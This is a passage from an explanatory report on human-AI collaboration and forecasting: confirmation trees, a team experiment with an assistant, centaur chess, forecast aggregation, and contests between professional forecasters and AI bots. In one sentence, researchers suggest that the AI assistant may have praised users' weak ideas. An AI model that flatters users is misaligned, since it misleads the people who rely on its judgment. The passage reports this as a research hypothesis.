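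However, the physicians and models never worked together, and the cases were written descriptions that editors chose partly for their educational value. Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit on what hospitals could expect. The models came from 2023 and 2024, and the best model gained the least from adding physicians. The method also requires a list of possible answers and a record of past cases to set the weights. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the project is developing similar tools for adapting to climate change. Setting the weights will be much harder there, because few earlier decisions have a known correct answer.

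In an experiment on cancer diagnosis, *Tool and Trainer? (2025)* found that people who had AI help during the task shared fewer errors than people who had none (25.7 versus 47.1 on a measure of common mistakes). Majority voting also improved accuracy more for the people with AI help than for those without it. AI advice therefore doesn't always destroy the diversity that makes groups useful by leading everyone to make the AI's mistakes, although a more persuasive or less accurate adviser might.

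*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler way to combine answers on yes-or-no decisions. A person and a machine decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie.

Let h be the chance that a person is right and m the chance that the machine is right, and assume that their errors are unrelated. The tree's accuracy is then

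hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. If each person is right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the tree's accuracy is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6%. That is higher than the accuracy of one person, the machine, or a majority vote among three people (78.4%).

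If the machine's accuracy rises to 90%, the tree reaches only 86.8%, so the people make the result worse. This happens because the tree overrules the machine only when both people disagree with it. Two people who are each right 70% of the time are both right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%, so when they agree, they are right 84% of the time (49 out of 58). Letting them overrule the machine therefore improves accuracy if the machine is right less often than that, and reduces it if the machine is right more often.

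Real people are a weaker check than the formula suggests because they tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six datasets, including skin cancer, criminal rearrests and forecasts of world events. The tree beat a vote among three people by 2 to 10 percentage points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions, but it was less accurate than the machine alone on all six datasets.

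In *Beyond AI advice*, the tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, twice as often as people accepted correct advice that contradicted them. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people receiving advice. Of the 34 disagreements in every 100 cases, the tree would settle about 21 correctly, the same number as if people had always followed the AI.

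The tree thus improves on advice largely because the machine's answer is chosen more often when it and a person disagree. Unlike full automation, the tree still ensures that at least one person has independently reached every final answer. For a hospital or a court that has to explain its decisions, that could be worth the cost of a second person, who is needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

### What happens when a team gets an assistant

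Spotting fake reviews is very different from inventing a new way to pay for antibiotics. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on more open-ended work at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In mid-2024, the researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Everyone spent a day on a real problem from their own business unit, producing five ideas, choosing one and developing it into a proposal. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

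Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. AI also helped individuals cover both sides of a problem. Without it, researchers favored technical ideas and commercial staff favored marketing ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI.

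The benefit of AI to people who already had a colleague is less certain. Pairs with AI scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, a difference small enough to be chance in an experiment of this size. Adding a second person also did little to improve the average quality of work done with AI. But pairs with AI produced more exceptional proposals. About 15% of theirs ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 8% from individuals with AI and 6% from individuals without it. The gap between pairs with AI and individuals with AI falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the gap is real, it matters for invention, where one excellent idea can be worth more than many good ones.

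People who used AI had better ideas but were worse at choosing among them. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have praised weak ideas, or that people understood an idea less well when they hadn't thought of it themselves. The ideas were good enough that the AI users still did better overall. A group might do better still by using AI to generate options and then debating which to pursue without it, although the experiment didn't test this.

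The experiment also had no AI-only condition, so it can show augmentation but not synergy. Many participants took more than three-quarters of their proposals' sentences from the assistant, so the AI could plausibly have written competitive proposals by itself, but some of those participants may have contributed a great deal through their instructions and corrections.

### How the advantage disappeared in chess

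Chess has the longest record of people working with a machine that kept improving. After computers overtook the best players, for a time teams of people and programs could still beat programs alone. Eight large online tournaments between 2005 and 2008 let players use any software they liked, and people called these teams centaurs.

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the games of freestyle chess teams with those of programs playing alone in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). He used a newer program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances by teams and 849 by computers from the same years. Teams had 85 of the best 100 performances when ranked by the share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by the average size of their errors. Humans did contribute in those years, but the size of their contribution depended on the measure.

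According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person in a centaur usually didn't add much chess judgment, but decided which program to trust when the programs recommended different moves. This stopped helping once the programs became strong enough. Later, programs with quite different designs appeared, and choosing between them became useful again, but by then another program could make the choice.

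It is hard to say exactly when the human advantage ended. Marginal Revolution wrote in February 2024 that it had been gone "for years", and the large tournaments whose results could have given a more precise date stopped in 2008. In Regan's comparison, the old teams still led on matching moves when the computers included programs from as late as 2013. But the teams had played years earlier, so this doesn't show that a person could have improved a 2013 program.

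The confirmation tree's arithmetic describes the same process. People's corrections improve a machine's answers until the machine becomes more reliable than their reasons for overruling it, and after that their corrections make the answers worse. Chess players stayed useful for longer by choosing between programs instead of choosing moves, but each game had a clear result from which programmers could learn to automate that job too. Choosing between two pandemic plans doesn't produce such a steady supply of results, so people may keep that job for longer, although they would also find it harder to prove that they do it better than a machine.

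## How pooling forecasts makes a crowd accurate

People who forecast events, unlike those who choose between pandemic plans, usually find out whether they were right. Researchers have used this feedback to compare ways of pooling many people's judgments without AI. The best methods predict events well up to a year or two ahead. It is much harder to tell whether they can predict catastrophes decades away, or the effects of a policy that nobody has tried.

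### Scoring a forecast

Researchers can only pool and score forecasts that people express as numbers. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, recall that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a plan to invade Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success. The Chiefs' report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance", which Kennedy allegedly took to mean a higher probability.

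The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a ceasefire will hold and a 20% chance that there will be a coup. If the ceasefire holds and there is no coup, the squared gaps are (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04, for a Brier score of 0.065. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some tournaments add the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score.

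Forecasters get the best expected score by saying what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first term and can make it zero by reporting p. The second term is the uncertainty that remains. Even someone who correctly gives an 80% chance to every event will score 0.16 on average, because a fifth of the events won't happen.

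### Why averaging reduces error

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 60%, 90% and 90%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16, 0.01 and 0.01, which average 0.06. Their average forecast is 80%, which has a squared error of 0.04. Unless everyone gives the same forecast, the average forecast always has a smaller squared error than the forecasters have on average.

To see why, call each person's forecast fᵢ, the average forecast f̄ and the outcome y. Each person's error has two parts:

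fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Squaring this gives (fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y). Averaging over all the forecasters removes the last term, because their distances above and below their own average cancel out. Rearranging what is left gives

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The crowd's squared error therefore equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the forecasts. In the example, the three forecasts are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 away from their average. The squares of these distances average 0.02, and 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, which is the crowd's squared error.

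A crowd's average can be less accurate than its best members, as it is here, where the two people who said 90% did better. But averaging doesn't require knowing in advance who the best members are. It also barely reduces errors that everyone shares. If three people give 2%, 3% and 4% to an event that happens, their average squared error is about 0.94, and pooling reduces it by less than 0.0001. Adding people who guess wildly doesn't help, because they increase the average error along with the spread of the forecasts.

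### Weighting and extremizing

A crowd can improve on a simple average by giving more weight to people with better records. If each of the people who said 90% counts twice as much as the one who said 60%, the average rises from 80% to 84%, and the squared error falls from 0.04 to about 0.026. This helps only if past accuracy reflects lasting skill.

A less obvious improvement is extremizing, which means pushing the pooled forecast away from 50% and towards 0 or 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains it with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each correctly gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If they saw the same flip, the pooled forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips, the group has seen two heads, and the forecast should be 3/4. Averaging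 the two forecasts would still give 2/3, which is too low because each expert has evidence the other lacks.

The correction is easiest to write in odds, where a probability p has odds o = p/(1 − p). Give each forecaster a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1. The pooled odds are

O = (o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ)^a,

and the pooled probability is O/(1 + O). An exponent a above 1 extremizes, and one below 1 moves the forecast towards 50%. In the coin example, the experts' odds are 2 and the right answer has odds of 3, so a must be about 1.58. The less the experts' evidence overlaps, the larger a should be. In practice, researchers estimate it from questions whose answers they already know.

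*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that pushing the average forecast slightly away from 50% is more likely to help than to harm, for one common way of averaging and under the paper's model of how evidence is shared. But 50% is not always the right point to push away from. Suppose a kind of disaster normally has a 10% chance, and two experts with separate evidence each raise this to 20%. Since both found reasons for concern, their combined forecast should be above 20%, and about 36% if their evidence is independent. The formula with a = 1.58 would instead lower the 20% to 10%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) addresses this by including the starting probability in the calculation, and identifies cases where the combined forecast should be made less extreme. This matters for most civilizational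 risks because their starting probabilities are low.

### The Good Judgment Project

The best test of these methods was a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities for events such as changes of leadership, pandemics and international negotiations. Mellers and Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year. It collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on about 500 questions.

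The project ran experiments on its volunteers. Some took a short interactive course, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average different estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others worked in teams that shared information and questioned one another's reasoning. At the end of each year, the project put the most accurate 2%, the superforecasters, into elite teams. According to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, the training, the teams and the elite teams all improved calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and resolution (how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't).

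In data from the last three years, trained teams had an average Brier score 28% lower than untrained individuals, which is the combined effect of training and teamwork. The superforecasters' average was 51% lower, partly because the project chose them for their accuracy. If they had mostly been lucky, they would have fallen back towards the average the next year, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed accurate for two years running, over hundreds of questions. They also had better teammates by then, so the result doesn't show how much of their accuracy came from individual skill.

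Better forecasters tended to be more intelligent, know more about politics and be more willing to look for evidence against their own views. Of their habits, how often they updated their forecasts best predicted their accuracy. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a statistical model that combined such traits with training and teamwork had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy. That accounts for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters, much more than average IQ or social sensitivity explained in Woolley's groups.

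To produce its final forecasts, the project gave more weight to people who had been more accurate and put in more effort, discounted old forecasts, and then pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. These forecasts were as much as 60% more accurate than the simple average of a control group within the project. Mellers and colleagues say only that the project beat rival teams by "a wide margin". They also report that its methods made volunteers 30% more accurate than professional intelligence analysts, some of whom had classified information.

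These results are strong evidence that ordinary people can become much better forecasters when they are trained, selected and organized. They don't show that people still forecast better than machines. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals' lead over a team of the ten best AI programs was too small to be statistically significant.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market pools forecasts through prices. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 60 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to gain 10 cents on each contract, so they have a reason to buy. Buying raises the price, and selling by traders who think the chance is lower brings it down, until few people expect to profit from trading further. The price is then roughly the crowd's estimate of the event's probability.

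A prediction market weights forecasts automatically, because confident traders bet more and those who are often right end up with more money to bet. The organizer of a poll has to calculate weights from past scores. But a market also gives more influence to people who became rich in other ways. Traders have a reason to keep what they know to themselves until they have placed their bets, while members of a forecasting team gain by sharing it at once. A poll's organizer can also extremize the combined forecast (move it closer to 0% or 100%) and read the forecasters' reasons.

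The 30% advantage over intelligence analysts is some evidence in favor of well-run polls, because the study Mellers and colleagues cite for it examined the intelligence community's internal prediction market. But the two groups differed in both their members and their methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of polling. Organizers can look for skill under either system. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) measured it by Brier scores in polls and by earnings in markets, and they advise organizers who have the resources to start with thousands of forecasters.

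*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that prediction markets became a multibillion-dollar industry in 2026. More money should help on questions that resolve soon, but it doesn't solve the problem of distant ones. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract certain to pay $1 in 74 years is worth less than 6 cents today. Its price then reflects interest rates as much as the event's probability, unless the market pays interest on the money traders put in. Bets on human extinction have the further problem that nobody could collect the winnings.

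### Experts and superforecasters on catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to apply the lessons of the Good Judgment Project to such questions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. From June to October they made forecasts, explained them in writing and argued with one another. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuading others.

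The experts and superforecasters ended with very different forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The groups disagreed most about AI. The experts gave it a 3% chance of causing extinction, and the superforecasters gave it about 0.4%.

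Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views. They note that this would be puzzling if both sides were carefully weighing the same evidence. They attribute it to people looking for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they could not be proved wrong until far in the future. In support, they point out that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

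The format may be partly to blame. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought the arguments were spread over too many questions. The organizers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15, which left little time for central disputes such as how suddenly AI might surpass people. Another participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback from others. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may not have been typical. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had also attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement whose members pay special attention to these risks.

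Better discussion might have brought the two sides closer, but agreement wouldn't have shown that they were right. Astral Codex Ten observes that they already gave similar answers where there was a long record to work from, as with global warming or declarations of health emergencies, but diverged over things that had never happened. The institute also surveyed the public, and the answers were about a million times lower when it asked for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage. Experienced forecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but pooling can't remove an error that the wording causes in everyone's answers.

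### What they predicted about AI

Enough time has passed to check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probabilities that forecasters gave to what actually happened, which show that they badly underestimated AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
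| AI's score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecast of 2.3% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but not across all the questions, partly because they were even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

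Pooling helped, as the identity predicts. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant's. But on these questions, even the median of a large and carefully chosen group didn't beat a simple program that only extended current trends.

Later panels made the same mistake about AI. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey for the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. The panel's 10% forecast for 2027 may still prove right, but only because the question doesn't count a solution until the institute that awards the prizes accepts it, at least two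 years after publication. A superforecaster interviewed in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gave 2% for 2027 because of that rule, and 40% for 2030.

The rule doesn't explain the errors elsewhere. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September. In a survey from April and May 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, respondents predicted the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time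 by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours, and a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzed predictions from 421 people who expected rapid progress, most of them early in AI careers. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated AI on one coding test and underestimated it by 20 points on a cybersecurity test. They also expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualized revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The scenario *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who created the scenario, first estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running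 at 65% of the predicted pace, then raised the estimate to about 75%.

The superforecasters' skill at geopolitics evidently didn't carry over to a technology that was changing unusually fast. A crowd that mixed them with people who expected rapid progress would have made errors in both directions, which is when averaging helps most. But it is hard to know beforehand which forecasters' errors will offset each other.

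### Rare, distant and conditional events

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on any long-term risk. The experts were less wrong about AI's progress, but the results don't show that they are more likely to be right about its dangers. More questions will resolve in 2030, but most people now deciding how to respond to these risks must do so before the questions about 2100 resolve.

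Even waiting wouldn't settle the disagreement over extinction. Suppose someone in 2022 thought the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.4% equally credible. If AI hasn't caused extinction by 2100, that person should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50% to only 50.7%, since both groups thought survival very likely. We could learn much more from a hundred independent risks of the same size. If each had a 3% chance, there would be only a 5% chance of escaping all of them, compared with 67% if each had a 0.4% chance. Forecasters can build up such a record on elections or coups, but not on human extinction, where there is only one outcome to observe.

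The tournament used a partial substitute called reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Past experiments support the method, and participants who did well on it gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. But someone can predict a group's opinion perfectly even when the group is wrong, as whole groups were in their forecasts of AI progress.

Another problem is that policy forecasts are usually conditional. An official might ask how much antibiotic resistance there will be if governments restrict farm antibiotics, and how much if they don't. Only one of these will happen, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. Scoring the remaining forecast doesn't measure the policy's effect. Governments may act only where resistance is already rising quickly, so a forecaster could correctly predict more resistance with restrictions than without them,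 even if restrictions help. Randomly choosing which regions restrict antibiotics first would separate the effect of restrictions from the reasons governments adopt them, but governments can rarely randomize who joins a treaty.

When a question has no clear outcome, organizers sometimes let a panel decide the answer. This can change what the forecast means, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out. The institute had asked what percentage of its panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, then presented the average answer of 23% as the probability of rapid progress. These quantities are different because a forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of panelists to call it rapid.

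## Forecasts by people with AI help and by AI alone

Groups with good tools might match autonomous AI at forecasting because their forecasts are already close to the best possible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) similarly predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools.

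Narayanan and Kapoor make this prediction because many outcomes depend partly on accidents that nobody could foresee, which sets a minimum error for every forecaster. They think trained people are already close to that minimum. In chess, by contrast, people played so imperfectly that computers had plenty of room to overtake them. Alexander, who generally disagrees with the two, wrote in July 2026 that he had thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation.

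### People with an AI assistant

IARPA, whose tournament the Good Judgment Project won, later ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition for systems that combined human judgment with machine forecasts. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) cites several reports, including one by Benjamin and colleagues (2023), that such combinations did better than either source alone. In an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues with 991 people, an assistant built on the language model GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. This result doesn't show whether people with the assistant also beat AI working alone.

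*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) made that comparison in a small pilot with 35 people without AI and 42 who could use one of four language models. They worked in teams of three, but each person entered their own forecasts on ten questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. The questions resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Ming multiplied Brier scores by 100, so someone who always answers 50% scores 25.

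| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's prices | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.6, slightly lower than that of people without it but more than twice that of the models alone. Those who used the AI to check a guess did worse on average than if they had answered 50% every time. Only the nine who reasoned with the AI beat the models, scoring 3.8 against 4.6 for each of the two best models. The market did slightly better than these nine, at 3.5, although Ming describes them as matching or exceeding it.

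Nine people are far too few to establish that anyone can beat AI by working this way. Ming also sorted the participants afterwards, according to how they had worked, so comparing the groups can't show that working style caused the accuracy. Some of the nine may have known the market's price, since Ming's notes describe people in this group asking what the market might be missing. Oddly, people who adopted the models' answers had almost twice the models' error. Ming excluded one participant with a negative Brier score, which is impossible for an average of squares, so at least one error got into the data. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger replication with the categories fixed in advance.

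Among people without AI, those who scored higher on reasoning tests made better forecasts. Among people with AI, reasoning scores hardly mattered (a correlation with error of −0.10), while those who were better at taking another's perspective made somewhat smaller errors (−0.32). Riedl and Weidmann found something similar with exam questions. If the pattern holds up, groups should choose forecasters differently once they have AI. Ming also gave 30 other people a model that replied with questions instead of answers. A slightly larger share of them reasoned with it (30%, compared with 21%), but those who would probably have copied an answer did no better than people without AI. Users rated the model about 1 or 2 out of 10.

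### When a weaker forecast improves a stronger one

People's forecasts might still improve an AI's if a formula combines them, so that nobody has to judge when the AI is wrong. Tiwari and colleagues call this possible improvement "combination value" and show that a second forecast can provide it even when it is less accurate than the first.

For each question, let e be the error of the forecast already held (the forecast minus the outcome) and d the disagreement (the second forecast minus the first). Moving a fraction λ of the way towards the second forecast changes the error to e + λd. The average squared error is then

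mean(e²) + 2λ mean(de) + λ² mean(d²).

This is lowest when λ = −mean(de)/mean(d²). Substituting that value shows how much lower it is than the original mean(e²):

combination value = [mean(de)]² / mean(d²).

Suppose a market gives a 60% chance to a ceasefire that happens and a 20% chance to a coup that doesn't, while a language model gives 90% and 50%. The market's errors are −0.4 and 0.2, for a Brier score of 0.10. The model's are −0.1 and 0.5, for a worse score of 0.13. The model's forecast is 0.3 higher on both questions, so mean(d²) is 0.09, and mean(de) is (−0.12 + 0.06)/2 = −0.03. The best λ is therefore 1/3, and the combination value is 0.0009/0.09 = 0.01. The blended forecasts are 70% and 30%, with a Brier score of 0.09, lower than either source's.

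The model helps here because its forecast differs from the market's in the right direction on the question where the market is more wrong. If these differences were unrelated to the market's errors, mean(de) would be zero and the best blend would give the model no weight. This example also uses a λ chosen after the outcomes were known. Real forecasters have to estimate λ from earlier questions, and their estimate may not suit the next ones.

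Tiwari and colleagues asked four openly available language models 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a set of statistical models. The language models could not search the web or see the existing forecasts. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, yet combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35% (plausible range 1.8% to 4.9%). The researchers had already corrected the existing forecasts for over- and underconfidence, so the gain came from information the models added.

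The gain was similar on 1,173 newer questions that the researchers had set aside as a check, but it could have been chance. They collected the models' forecasts after the events. Each model's training data ended at least 31 days before the forecast date, but that doesn't completely rule out a model having seen something about the outcome. The models got about 20% of the weight in the blend where few people had traded or forecast, and 3% where participation was highest. On 520 questions, the blend also improved on the statistical models by nearly 3%. A tool-only path that allowed only statistical models would lose that improvement.

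The same formula shows when a human crowd would improve a stronger AI. Take the AI's forecast as the one already held, and let u be the crowd's error. Since d = u − e, mean(de) equals mean(eu) − mean(e²), and the crowd deserves some weight whenever mean(eu) is smaller than mean(e²). Let s and t be the square roots of the AI's and the crowd's Brier scores, and let r = mean(eu)/(st), which measures how closely their errors move together. The condition becomes

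r < s/t.

If the AI's Brier score is 0.0625 and the crowd's is 0.09, s is 0.25 and t is 0.30, so adding the crowd's forecasts improves on the AI's if r is below 0.83. With r at 0.7, the best blend gives the crowd 21% of the weight and has a Brier score about 3% lower than the AI's alone.

The AI's and the crowd's forecast errors tend to be correlated. When a candidate with a 10% chance wins an election, for example, both are probably wrong by a wide margin in the same direction. As the AI improves, s/t falls and the condition becomes harder to meet. If the AI's forecast already makes the best use of everything the crowd knows, r equals s/t and the crowd adds nothing. To improve the forecast, people therefore need information or judgment that the AI lacks. A diplomat may know what was said in a closed meeting, and a nurse may notice an outbreak before it appears in any data.

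People also need to forecast before they see the AI's answer. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, combining forecasts added roughly half as much value when the language models received the existing forecast before making their own.

### Professionals against bots

Since 2024, Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run the most direct contests between people and AI. It matches ten professionals with strong records on its site against a team of the ten bots with the best results on other questions. The bots are programs that research a question and submit a forecast with no person involved. Neither side sees the other's forecasts.

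On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the outcome that occurred. A negative score means the professionals did better. The table uses figures from Wilson and reverses the sign to show the professionals' average lead.

| Contest | Professionals' lead, points per question | Statistically significant |
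|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

A lead of 20 points is like giving the right answer a 61% probability when the bots give it 50%, while a lead of 0.26 points is like giving it 60.2% when the bots give it 60%. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, which means two equally good teams would differ by at least this much in more than nine out of ten such contests. Any real lead was probably small, though the result doesn't prove that the teams were equal.

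The professionals' lead over the bots grew from 2024 to 2025, possibly because Metaculus changed its mix of questions. It used only yes-or-no questions in 2024 and added numerical and multiple-choice ones in 2025, on which the professionals tended to have a larger lead. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that leading models appeared to beat the Metaculus crowd on 464 questions but did significantly worse than a group of experts. The bots' large gain on the experts came between the middle of 2025 and early 2026.

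The professionals and the bots worked under very different conditions in the spring contest. The professionals had three days for each question, could see one another's forecasts and could discuss them. The bots had 90 minutes and worked separately, and Metaculus combined their answers. Metaculus describes no rule against professionals using AI in its account of the contest. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. De Neufville is a forecaster who works with Preseen, which makes one of the bots.

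The contest may therefore have roughly compared autonomous programs with a group of people who talk to each other and use AI as they like, which is the comparison that matters for a tool-only path. If so, the group matched the agents in accuracy. But Metaculus didn't measure how much AI the professionals used. If they used little, a group that made better use of it might have won clearly. If they used a lot, the near tie is the best such a group could manage.

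As individuals, people still did better than most bots. In a combined ranking, professionals would have taken nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the first four. In the spring, teams of two to ten bots did better than the best single bot, scoring about −2 against its −4.5. Adding weaker bots lowered the score, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12 in the summer.

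People and bots also compete individually in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about 50 questions. According to Alexander, people took the first two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's bot came third. De Neufville writes that bots held first place and five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on August 20, when it was still running. With so few questions, luck strongly affects the ranking.

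In Metaculus' *AI system beat human pros in forecasting tournament by 2030?*, forecasters gave a 98% chance that an AI system would beat a team of professionals in at least one tournament before 2030. But the probability would be about the same if the bots were only as good as the professionals. If each contest were a coin toss, the bots would have a 99.8% chance of winning at least one of the next nine. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would fail only if AI won repeatedly and by a clear margin on questions about geopolitics, while Metaculus also asks about gasoline prices and sports.

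### ForecastBench and the market's price

The Forecasting Research Institute runs another long comparison, called ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the rest from records such as share prices and temperatures. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then turns these into a final answer. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. The institute warned that the results were more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

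*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the human forecasts in the comparison come from 39 superforecasters who each forecast once, on July 21, 2024. AI systems have answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it rescales them as the pool of questions changes. This can make the published numbers misleading. For example, the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because of the rescaling, although they had made no new forecasts.

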